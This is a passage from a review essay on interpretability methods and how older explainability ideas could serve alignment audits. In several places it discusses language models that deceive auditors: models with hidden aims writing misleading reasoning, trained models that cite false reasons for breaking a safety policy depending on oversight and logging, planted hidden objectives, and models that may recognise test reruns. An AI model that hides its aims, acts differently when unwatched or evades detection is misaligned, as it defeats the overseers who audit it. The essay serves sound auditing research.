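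| Feature attribution | Returned after early mechanistic work had defined itself against it | Gradient-based attribution to internal components | Experiments on the network more often follow |
| Models interpretable by design | Partly inherited, partly similar | Networks with few connections or with built-in concepts | Many are research specimens, not replacements for black boxes |
| The affected person as audience | Dropped, with good reason for audits before release | Public accounts of incidents | Nobody receives reasons for a decision about them |
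| Contestability | Dropped for individuals | Claims that other researchers can refute | Experts do the contesting |
| Calibrated trust | Lost without much argument | No standard counterpart | Studies measure whether auditors succeed, not when they believe a tool |
| Studies with participants | Mostly replaced | AI judges and auditing agents | A few games still use human teams |

### Random networks

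In the scrambling test of 2018, researchers checked whether a saliency map changed when they scrambled the network's learned weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) cite that test and apply it to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies of the same models with random weights. Another language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated the feature.

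In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers also fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring could therefore detect a complete lack of structure but not a lack of learning.

A likely reason is that a random network still processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday", which is very easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The average score did not reflect this difference.

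Two autoencoders can get the same average score with entirely different features, so finding similar scores for random and trained networks mainly discredits the score. That makes the result less damaging than the one for guided backpropagation, whose maps of the same photograph barely changed after the network's weights were scrambled. The result also depends on the model's size. Random networks scored lower than trained ones when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had seen a clear difference in their one-layer model.

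In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder but not the language model. One version kept the features' directions at their random starting values, another did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active, and a third let the directions move only a little. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when researchers used single features as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour.

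The third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a turn that large can bring a direction within about 53 degrees of any target. A good score from this version is therefore weaker evidence than a good score from a version with fully frozen parts.

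The same researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could check how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which makes these autoencoders less promising for finding rare, dangerous features.

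### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, even if the model doesn't represent the relevant information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a simple way to measure this. It studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was randomly given one of 45 tags, so "dog" might always have tag 17. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these tags, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

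They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes would have seemed equally informative from the real task alone. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers, because the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second.

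Other researchers accepted the need for controls but disputed their design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task gives each word only one tag, while in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, and reported that this needed less tuning. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the researchers' other experiments suggested it was the most selective. They explained the conflict by arguing that random tags do not guarantee that the activations are useless for the control task.

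Control tasks are still in use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought would let a model solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting each one's position in the chain. To control for this, the researchers improved on a method they credit to Hewitt and Liang by training control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. All 50 of the real probes in the main results beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

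### Concept vectors and steering vectors

TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets a user test a concept of her own choosing. Suppose she wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras:

1. She collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. She trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction that points towards the striped side is the concept vector, v.
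3. For each zebra photograph, she calculates how a tiny step along v would change the zebra score.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

If S is the zebra score and a is the activations for one photograph, the third step is

sensitivity = ∇S(a) · v

If the sensitivity is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Repeating the procedure with different random photographs helps rule out meaningless vectors.

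A steering vector can be made in nearly the same way as a TCAV concept vector. The one that Anthropic's researchers subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations also came from two contrasting sets of examples. Barez and colleagues describe concept vectors as generally giving no causal evidence. This is slightly harsh, since TCAV's derivative does give the effect of a very small change to the activations, but that may not predict the effect of the large change that steering makes.

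Despite the resemblance, steering vectors seem to have a separate origin from TCAV. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect them to the arithmetic that language researchers did with word vectors after 2013, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". TCAV was also meant for people who had a question about a model but didn't want to study its internals, while steering mostly serves people who build or audit models.

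### Simulatability without people

Hase and Bansal had asked students to predict a model's answers from explanations. Since 2023, a language model has usually done the predicting. Heap and colleagues trace the method to work by Bills and colleagues that year, which had three steps:

1. A language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a short description, such as "words about the sea".
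2. Given only the description, a language model predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of a passage.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

Suppose a neuron's activity on five words is 0, 8, 1, 0 and 9, and the predictions based on its description are 0, 9, 0, 0 and 7. The correlation is 0.97, so the description looks excellent. Later researchers replaced the predicted number for each word with a yes-or-no judgement, which takes less compute.

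The automated scores follow the same logic as the human experiments, in which an explanation is good if it allows correct predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017 that people make these predictions. Researchers who use the automated scores usually cite the 2023 work for them, so the idea was probably rediscovered, though it is hard to prove that someone had not read the 2017 paper.

The change in what is tested matters more than the switch from students to automated scoring. The students predicted what the model would do, while the automated score measures only whether a description fits the activity of one small part of the model, which may have no effect on the output. Somebody could have a perfect description of every neuron and still not know what the model will answer. Features from a random network can also get high scores.

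### Faithfulness of written reasoning

Researchers now apply Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, almost unchanged, to chains of thought. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's definition and lists a series of papers since 2023 on reasoning that sounds right but does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

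In one common test, a researcher asks a model a set of questions, then asks them again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers it. In an invented example, the model changes 40 of 100 answers to match the hint and mentions the hint in its reasoning for 10 of those 40. In most of the other 30 cases, the reasoning leaves out what changed the answer. The planted hint plays the same role as the hospital tag in the faulty X-ray models.

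In another test, which resembles deleting pixels, the researcher cuts the model's written reasoning short or inserts a mistake, then lets the model answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the part the researcher removed or changed.

The two tests can disagree because they detect different failures. An answer can depend on the written reasoning even when that reasoning omits the hint that misled it. A model may need every written step to solve an arithmetic problem but none to answer an easy factual question.

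A chain of thought is both more useful and more dangerous than a heat map. A language model's reasoning becomes part of its input as it generates more text, so it helps produce the answer, whereas a heat map is drawn afterwards by another method and isn't used by the network. Madsen and colleagues say that training does not structurally couple the text to the computation. That is right about what the training rewards, but it understates how much a model can depend on what it has written. The danger is that a model with hidden aims might write its reasoning to mislead the reader, while a heat map involves no such intent.

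### Readable models

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should stop trying to explain black boxes used for decisions about bail, parole or medical care, and build interpretable models instead.

Rudin's first argument was that making a model readable usually reduces accuracy only a little when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or criminal record. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a defendant to predict reoffending, but a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicted it equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped much more, because the team could find and correct faults in the data.

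She also argued that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions but misidentify the reasons for them. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a second model could imitate COMPAS by using race when COMPAS does not. She thought ProPublica had made this mistake when it fitted a simple formula to the scores.

Her other arguments were about the people who use the tool. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to factor that in themselves, and they may not know it is missing. A long questionnaire also makes typing errors more likely. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of questionnaires contain at least one error.

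Rudin's argument for using inherently interpretable models is strong for bail and credit decisions, but it doesn't transfer easily to language models. Nobody has a simple rule-based model that can write software, so alignment researchers had good reason not to wait for one. They have nevertheless begun to train networks designed to be interpretable.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

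One circuit, with nine connections in total, closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. A neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it was single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the quoted text. Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and when they tested one, the model closed the brackets wrongly. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

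These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They see the models partly as objects of study that might reveal patterns to look for in larger networks. Rudin wanted readable models to replace black boxes, so the two approaches are more alike in method than in purpose.

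Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined how readable the surviving weights are. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

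A recovery of 1 means the rule covers every place where the weight helps. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the damage, restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 percent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. This improves on scoring descriptions of neurons because it tests whether a part of the model affects the output.

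On new text, only about 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's model passed reliably, even though the network was built to be easy to interpret. The figure for an ordinary small Pythia model was 0.4 percent. In that model, 12 percent had passed on the text used to write the rules, so most of those rules did not generalise.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Its model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only eight can be active at once. These neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test of descriptions, against 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well with an eighth as many neurons. Because the researchers know which neurons produce each output, they can use the model to check other interpretability methods. When they trained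 a sparse autoencoder on one layer, its directions matched the real ones with an average similarity of 0.465, where 1 is perfect. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. This is the kind of test with known answers that Casper wanted in 2023, although it uses a five-layer model.

The largest recent attempt, Steerling-8B, is closer to Rudin's original proposal. It comes from Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, who work with Julius Adebayo, the leader of the first scrambling tests. The model passes its computation through a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts, plus a remainder for anything those concepts don't cover. Users can see how much each concept contributed to the output and increase or decrease its influence. The design explicitly builds on concept bottleneck models, which since 2020 have made classifiers base their predictions on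 concepts that people specify.

Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because the computing power differed, this comparison can't show how much interpretability itself reduced performance. The researchers' experiments with and without the concept layer are better evidence. In those experiments, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

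Adding up named contributions is still far from understanding the model. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that every component is readable, and they warn that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Detecting hidden aims is harder still, because someone has to name the concepts in advance. Barez and colleagues therefore think that sparse models, which form their own features, may work better for unknown dangers.

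### The people who dropped out

When researchers began auditing models before release, they had a good reason to stop writing explanations for the people affected. An unreleased model has not refused anyone a loan, the people it might harm are unknown, and a list of its features would mean little to them. But this reason applies only to pre-release audits. If a bank used a language model to screen loan applications, applicants would have the same questions as in 2016 and, in Europe, stronger rights to an answer. Those questions have been left to lawyers and to the researchers who still work on credit and medicine. Lindsey's wish to explain incidents clearly to the public is a partial exception, though the public is a much less specific audience than one refused applicant.

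One part of contestability, an individual's right to have a decision changed, has no place in an alignment audit. Lipton's other requirement, that an explanation make claims somebody could show to be false, has returned as a standard for researchers. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new failures.

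In one hypothetical example, a translation model makes a doctor male in Spanish when the English gives no gender. Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine word and call it evidence of bias. But if every doctor in their examples is a man, the neuron may respond to "doctor" or to "male". Sentences about male patients and female doctors could show which. A similar problem occurred in a real case, where a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

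Lee and colleagues also want to use interpretability to find and repair faults, which was the main use that companies reported in 2019. Debugging had remained an aim, but a secondary one, while the leading teams pursued complete reverse engineering. A suggestive picture is no longer enough, because the repair has to work and should leave other behaviour unchanged.

Calibrated trust is the clearest example of a goal that was lost when the community changed. DARPA had wanted users to rely on a system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Alignment researchers could fairly reply that a user can't judge a system's hidden aims from one answer, so the developer must decide before release whether to trust the system. But auditors then face the same problem with their tools, because they have to decide when to believe them. The false confessions in AuditBench and Mythos 5's references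 to a simulation both misled investigators at first. Auditing studies still mostly report how often investigators succeed, and seldom report whether they trusted each tool only when it was right.

Researchers had better reasons for using fewer participants. No group of people could rate 34 million features, and a human team can play each auditing game only once. Much of this work also falls under Suh and colleagues' exception for scientific discovery. There is also some evidence that automated scores of neuron descriptions agree closely with human ratings. But people who rate a description as sensible are judging something close to plausibility, so this agreement does not show that the description would help them find a fault.

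Some interpretability research still uses human participants. People took part in the first auditing game with a language model and in the search for the saboteurs, and Guide Labs used human annotators to study whether people could understand its concepts. These studies are small compared with the apartment experiments, but people who can audit a language model are much harder to find than people who can guess the price of an apartment.

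## Which dropped ideas would help alignment work now?

An early idea is worth reviving if it passes three tests:

1. It meets a need that alignment researchers have now.
2. Researchers dropped it for a reason that no longer holds, or for no good reason.
3. It still works if the model may be misleading the person who examines it.

Which tools are worth using can depend on whether a model gives misleading explanations. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one example, a model decides whether to break a safety policy based on three of ten facts: the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite facts that played no part in the decision. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's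 decisions, with or without one tool's output, and predicted others.

Asking the models to explain themselves worked at least as well as any tool that read their internals, as long as they answered truthfully. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based feature attribution, an older kind of method, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the newer sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The task suited attribution unusually well, though, because the decisions were based on a few clearly named facts.

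The table applies the tests to five candidates. "Inference" marks an extension to alignment audits that none of the works cited here proposes.

| Idea | Present need | Does the reason for neglect still hold? | If the model misleads | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled studies of audit tools | Auditors choose tools on thin evidence | Partly: experts are scarce, but AI auditors are not | Works if the test models also mislead | Published |
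| Measures of over-reliance | People and AI auditors both accept wrong readings | No: auditors are now the users | Matters more | Published for other AI aids; inference for activation tools |
| Contrastive explanations of incidents | Investigators need causes | No: experiments have become cheap | Partly works, since a model may recognise a rerun | Published for agents; inference as a standard for incident reports |
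| Reporting disagreement | Investigators treat agreement as evidence | There was no good reason | Helps when text and activations conflict | Published for attribution; inference for audits |
| Explanations that outsiders can contest | Companies mostly report on their own models | Yes for loan applicants, no for regulators | Works only if outsiders can run tests | Published for AI in general; inference for access to internals |

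### Does a tool improve the auditor's verdict?

Researchers often introduce a tool with examples in which it suggested the right cause of a model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described four puzzles that natural language autoencoders had helped explain, such as why a model answered an English prompt in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues later found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether the tool had made a difference.

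Barez and colleagues want such comparisons to become standard. Their 2026 framework judges a method on five dimensions: whether its scores match the effects of changing the parts it identifies, how much of the behaviour those parts account for, whether the findings survive a new random seed or a rewording, whether the parts really cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. They propose four tasks for the last of these:

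- **Prediction:** people see an explanation and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.
- **Identification:** people look for the cause of an error, with and without an explanation, while researchers record their accuracy and time.
- **Intervention:** people propose a fix, and researchers check whether it works.
- **Agreement:** several people explain the same finding independently, and researchers measure how far they agree.

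The score for the prediction task is

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without)

By this measure, LIME scored 0.11 on the income data in Hase and Bansal's experiment with students. A similar formula for debugging counts repaired errors instead of correct predictions. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to define the scope and choose baselines before applying a method, then report results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable ones. They acknowledge that studies with people are expensive, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher but unclear to a doctor, or the reverse.

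The identification task comes closest to an alignment audit. But a laboratory deciding whether to release a model needs to know specifically whether a tool makes auditors' final verdicts more accurate.

The strongest objection to studying this is that researchers must plant the objectives, which may make them too easy for the tools to find. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from the same tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They point out that narrow training often leaves concepts in a model's activations that are absent from the prompt. An auditor can then succeed by looking for anything out of place. A controlled study should therefore include models trained in several ways, and its result would still be an optimistic estimate of how well the tools work in real audits.

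### Fifty-five audits in each group

Suppose auditors find a hidden objective in 50 percent of cases without a tool and 75 percent with it. A study should have a good chance of detecting such a large improvement, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent (the study's power) while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false positive. The number of independent audits needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

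= 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.1875) / 0.0625 ≈ 55

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The whole study needs about 110 audits. If the tool raised the success rate only to 60 percent, each group would need about 385.

Four teams played the first auditing game with a language model. If a game compared four teams that had a tool with four that didn't, the difference would be statistically significant only if every team with the tool succeeded and every team without it failed. A tool that raised the success rate from 50 to 75 percent would produce that result about 2 percent of the time. A game this small can show that auditors can find an objective, but it provides very little evidence about how much a tool helps them.

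The larger study could use 56 models and 28 teams. Each team would audit four models, two with the tool and two without, in random order. Each model would go to one team with the tool and another without it, so neither condition would get easier models. That makes 56 audits per condition. The organisers should plan for a few more, because audits by the same team are not fully independent.

They would also need some models with no planted objective, because otherwise a tool that made auditors suspicious of every model would look effective. Teams without the tool should get the same amount of time. They could spend it on adversarial behavioural testing, which Christopher Potts would rely on first, according to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*.

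Twenty-eight qualified teams would be hard to recruit, but AI auditors can easily reach the number. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 audits for each set of tools, 16 on each of 56 models. These were not 896 independent audits, because some behaviours were much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it almost never found one model's opposition to AI regulation. If runs on the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the 896 would carry about as much information as

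896 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 105

independent audits. That is still enough to detect the improvement in the example, but adding models would help more than adding runs.

AI auditors are good substitutes for people only if they use the tools in similar ways. In AuditBench, the agent never tried the simple text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it, though a trained person might have. People and models also judge differently. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) had 15 online workers score responses against descriptions of a model's objectives, and their scores correlated with a language model's at only 0.497. It makes sense to screen many tools with AI auditors and then test the best few with people. For laboratories that already give much of their auditing to AI agents, the screening also directly tests their own practice.

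### Auditors who believe their tools

A tool that improves verdicts on average will still be wrong sometimes, so auditors need the calibrated trust that DARPA once wanted for users.

Expertise offers limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. In the 12 of 40 cases where the suggestion was deliberately wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

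AI auditors have a similar weakness. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools for checking whether an agent had completed a task. They then added a false note in which an expert contradicted the judge's verdict. The note overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived, then ruled that the agent had failed anyway. Two judges were Claude models, and in most of their harmful reversals they also reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert.

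*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether language models could find security flaws in code when given notes from an analysis program, some of them fabricated. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, because they gave the models no reason to look for the check. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because they prompted the models to search the code, where they found the check.

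Brown and colleagues mostly found the opposite. False condemnations did more damage than false approvals on four of their five datasets, while false approvals did more damage on the fifth, which consisted of software repairs. Which error does more damage may depend on how easily a judge can verify the claim. For example, a judge can compare a note about one safety check with the code more easily than they can verify an expert's overall verdict.

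*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes experiments that measure both how often people accept correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. A single figure for trust would hide the difference between these rates. Alignment audits would also benefit from measuring reliance on warnings and reassurances separately, because an auditor who believes a false reassurance may approve a dangerous model. Organisers of an auditing game could replace some of a tool's readings with readings from a different model and count how often auditors reject them. This test is an inference from work on other AI aids.

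AuditBench already contains a sign of the problem. Agents that received summaries from Petri, a program that holds test conversations with a model, tested the model themselves about a third as often as agents without the summaries. They found the concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the agents without summaries.

The main objection to these games is that nobody knows which readings are false in a real audit, and auditors who expect planted errors may be more careful than usual. But because auditors of real models seldom learn the correct answer, games may be their best chance to find out how far to trust a tool. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the correct answers came to rely more on a helpful AI adviser than on an unhelpful one, though they were far from perfect at this.

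Measurement would also show whether a remedy works. Liu and Gao's best prompt seemed to raise accuracy under false assurances by 18 points, but the gain did not recur on new data. Checking each note in a separate step raised accuracy on new data by 12 points for one model and by about half that for another, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The EU's AI Act relies on a weaker remedy, requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems be aware that they may over-rely on them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this duty into questions for developers.

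### Why did the model do this instead of that?

Incident investigators want to know why a model did something harmful instead of stopping or asking for help. Miller described explanations that make this kind of contrast, and they have become much cheaper to produce. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent test 5 to 15 edits to the prompt for each odd behaviour, and a complete investigation cost about $1 to $2.

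In one investigation, a model invented a file name when it used a tool. The prompt contained a rule to respond with "no other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A developer who learns this knows the cause and can try changing the rule.

Some people who study AI agents advocate contrastive explanations. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends them for agents such as self-driving vehicles, and *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) says an agent's report should include the condition that would reverse its decision. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it edited Claude Mythos 5's transcript to see what would make the model stop. Requiring such a comparison in every incident report would be a small further step.

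The comparison should come from experiments rather than from the model's own account. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such accounts, which helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. In a related test, models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same information about them.

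A capable model may recognise a rerun as a test and behave differently, which is a serious objection even to the experiments. Some possible causes also can't be isolated by editing the prompt. If investigators suspect that a model privately believed it was in a simulation, no single change to the prompt will remove only that belief, so they may need steering, which has its own uncertainties. They also need access to the model, which METR did not have after OpenAI deactivated the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. Developers could at least preserve a model until an investigation is over.

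### When methods disagree

Anthropic treated agreement between two activation tools as meaningful evidence about Mythos 5. If agreement counts as evidence, investigators should also report disagreement. They could adapt a measure that Krishna and colleagues designed for feature attributions:

feature agreement = number of inputs in both methods' top k / k

If two methods each list the five most important inputs and two inputs appear on both lists, the methods' agreement is 0.4. The measure compares only the lists because nearly all the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought the methods' raw scores were not comparable. Two tools that suggest possible hidden objectives could be compared in the same way, although this is an inference.

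Attribution methods often measure different things, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends some checks before a researcher reports that two methods substantively disagree. The researcher should confirm that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, that they use the same definitions and baselines, and that approximation error doesn't explain the difference. Auditors could similarly check that two tools read the same layer at the same point in the text.

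More than one explanation may pass even careful checks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied tiny networks that calculate whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Incompatible explanations of how a network did this passed the same validity test. An auditor who reports only one of them gives a false impression of certainty.

Disagreement between explanations may be most useful when a model is misleading. If the model's written reasoning cites one fact and an attribution method points to another, as could happen with the dishonest models in *Pando*, the auditor has a reason to run an experiment.

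### Explanations that a regulator can contest

Much of what the public knows about hidden behaviour in leading models comes from the companies that built them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that developers, supervisory bodies and affected people need different explanations, and that they also need records of which model version produced each output and a way to request reconsideration. The reason for leaving loan applicants out of pre-release audits never applied to regulators, because they may have to decide whether a company's safety claims are credible.

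To contest a claim, a regulator needs to know what evidence would show it to be false. Lee and colleagues connect their three standards for interpretability to different uses:

- **Falsifiable** claims help developers repair a known fault, because the proposed repair can fail.
- **Reproducible** claims help reveal bad reasoning behind correct answers, because the same finding should appear in new conditions.
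- **Predictive** claims help anticipate failures that no test has yet produced.

One example concerns models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets, a model could often get the answer right after seeing only one of the two sentences. Researchers suspected that models trained on both sentences used the same shortcut, but a later study found that they did not necessarily do so. A model could score well with or without the shortcut, so researchers had to look beyond the score to tell whether it used one.

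Lee and colleagues rated four kinds of method and found that none clearly met all three standards. Probes passed only reproducibility, and concept bottleneck models passed only falsifiability. Sparse autoencoders failed reproducibility and got "maybe" for the other two, while attention failed all three. These ratings are judgements, and the one for attention seems too harsh. Jain and Wallace tested a claim about attention and found evidence against it, so that claim was falsifiable.

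Regulators would also need to see evidence that did not fit the explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) recommends keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for researchers to develop guidelines by continuously reviewing work together.

The strongest objection is that none of this helps an outsider who sees only the results a company selects. A model that misled the company would also mislead a regulator who relied on the company's report. Regulators would need access to the model's internals and staff who could run their own tests. A starting point could be the Court of Justice's solution for trade secrets, in which the regulator decides how much others may see. Some secrecy would be justified, because publishing every detail of a detection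 method could help people train models to evade it.

### Trust as an end in itself

Interpretability research should not return to the goal of raising users' trust. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reasonably worried that people would not use models they didn't trust, but many people now trust language models too easily. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that models were very effective at persuading people about scientific reasoning questions, and were not clearly more persuasive when their answers were true than when they were false. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the models were wrong.

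A favourable attitude to AI can also make people less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a mistake if they viewed AI more favourably or if the correction took extra effort. A model with hidden aims could earn a very high trust score by being persuasive, so the goal of increasing trust fails in the case that matters most for alignment.

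The best argument for the old goal of increasing trust is that some people ignore systems that would help them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes the feeling of trust from appropriate reliance, and appropriate reliance covers this problem too. If a doctor ignores correct warnings, researchers can measure how often she does so and try to reduce it without making her more likely to accept incorrect ones.
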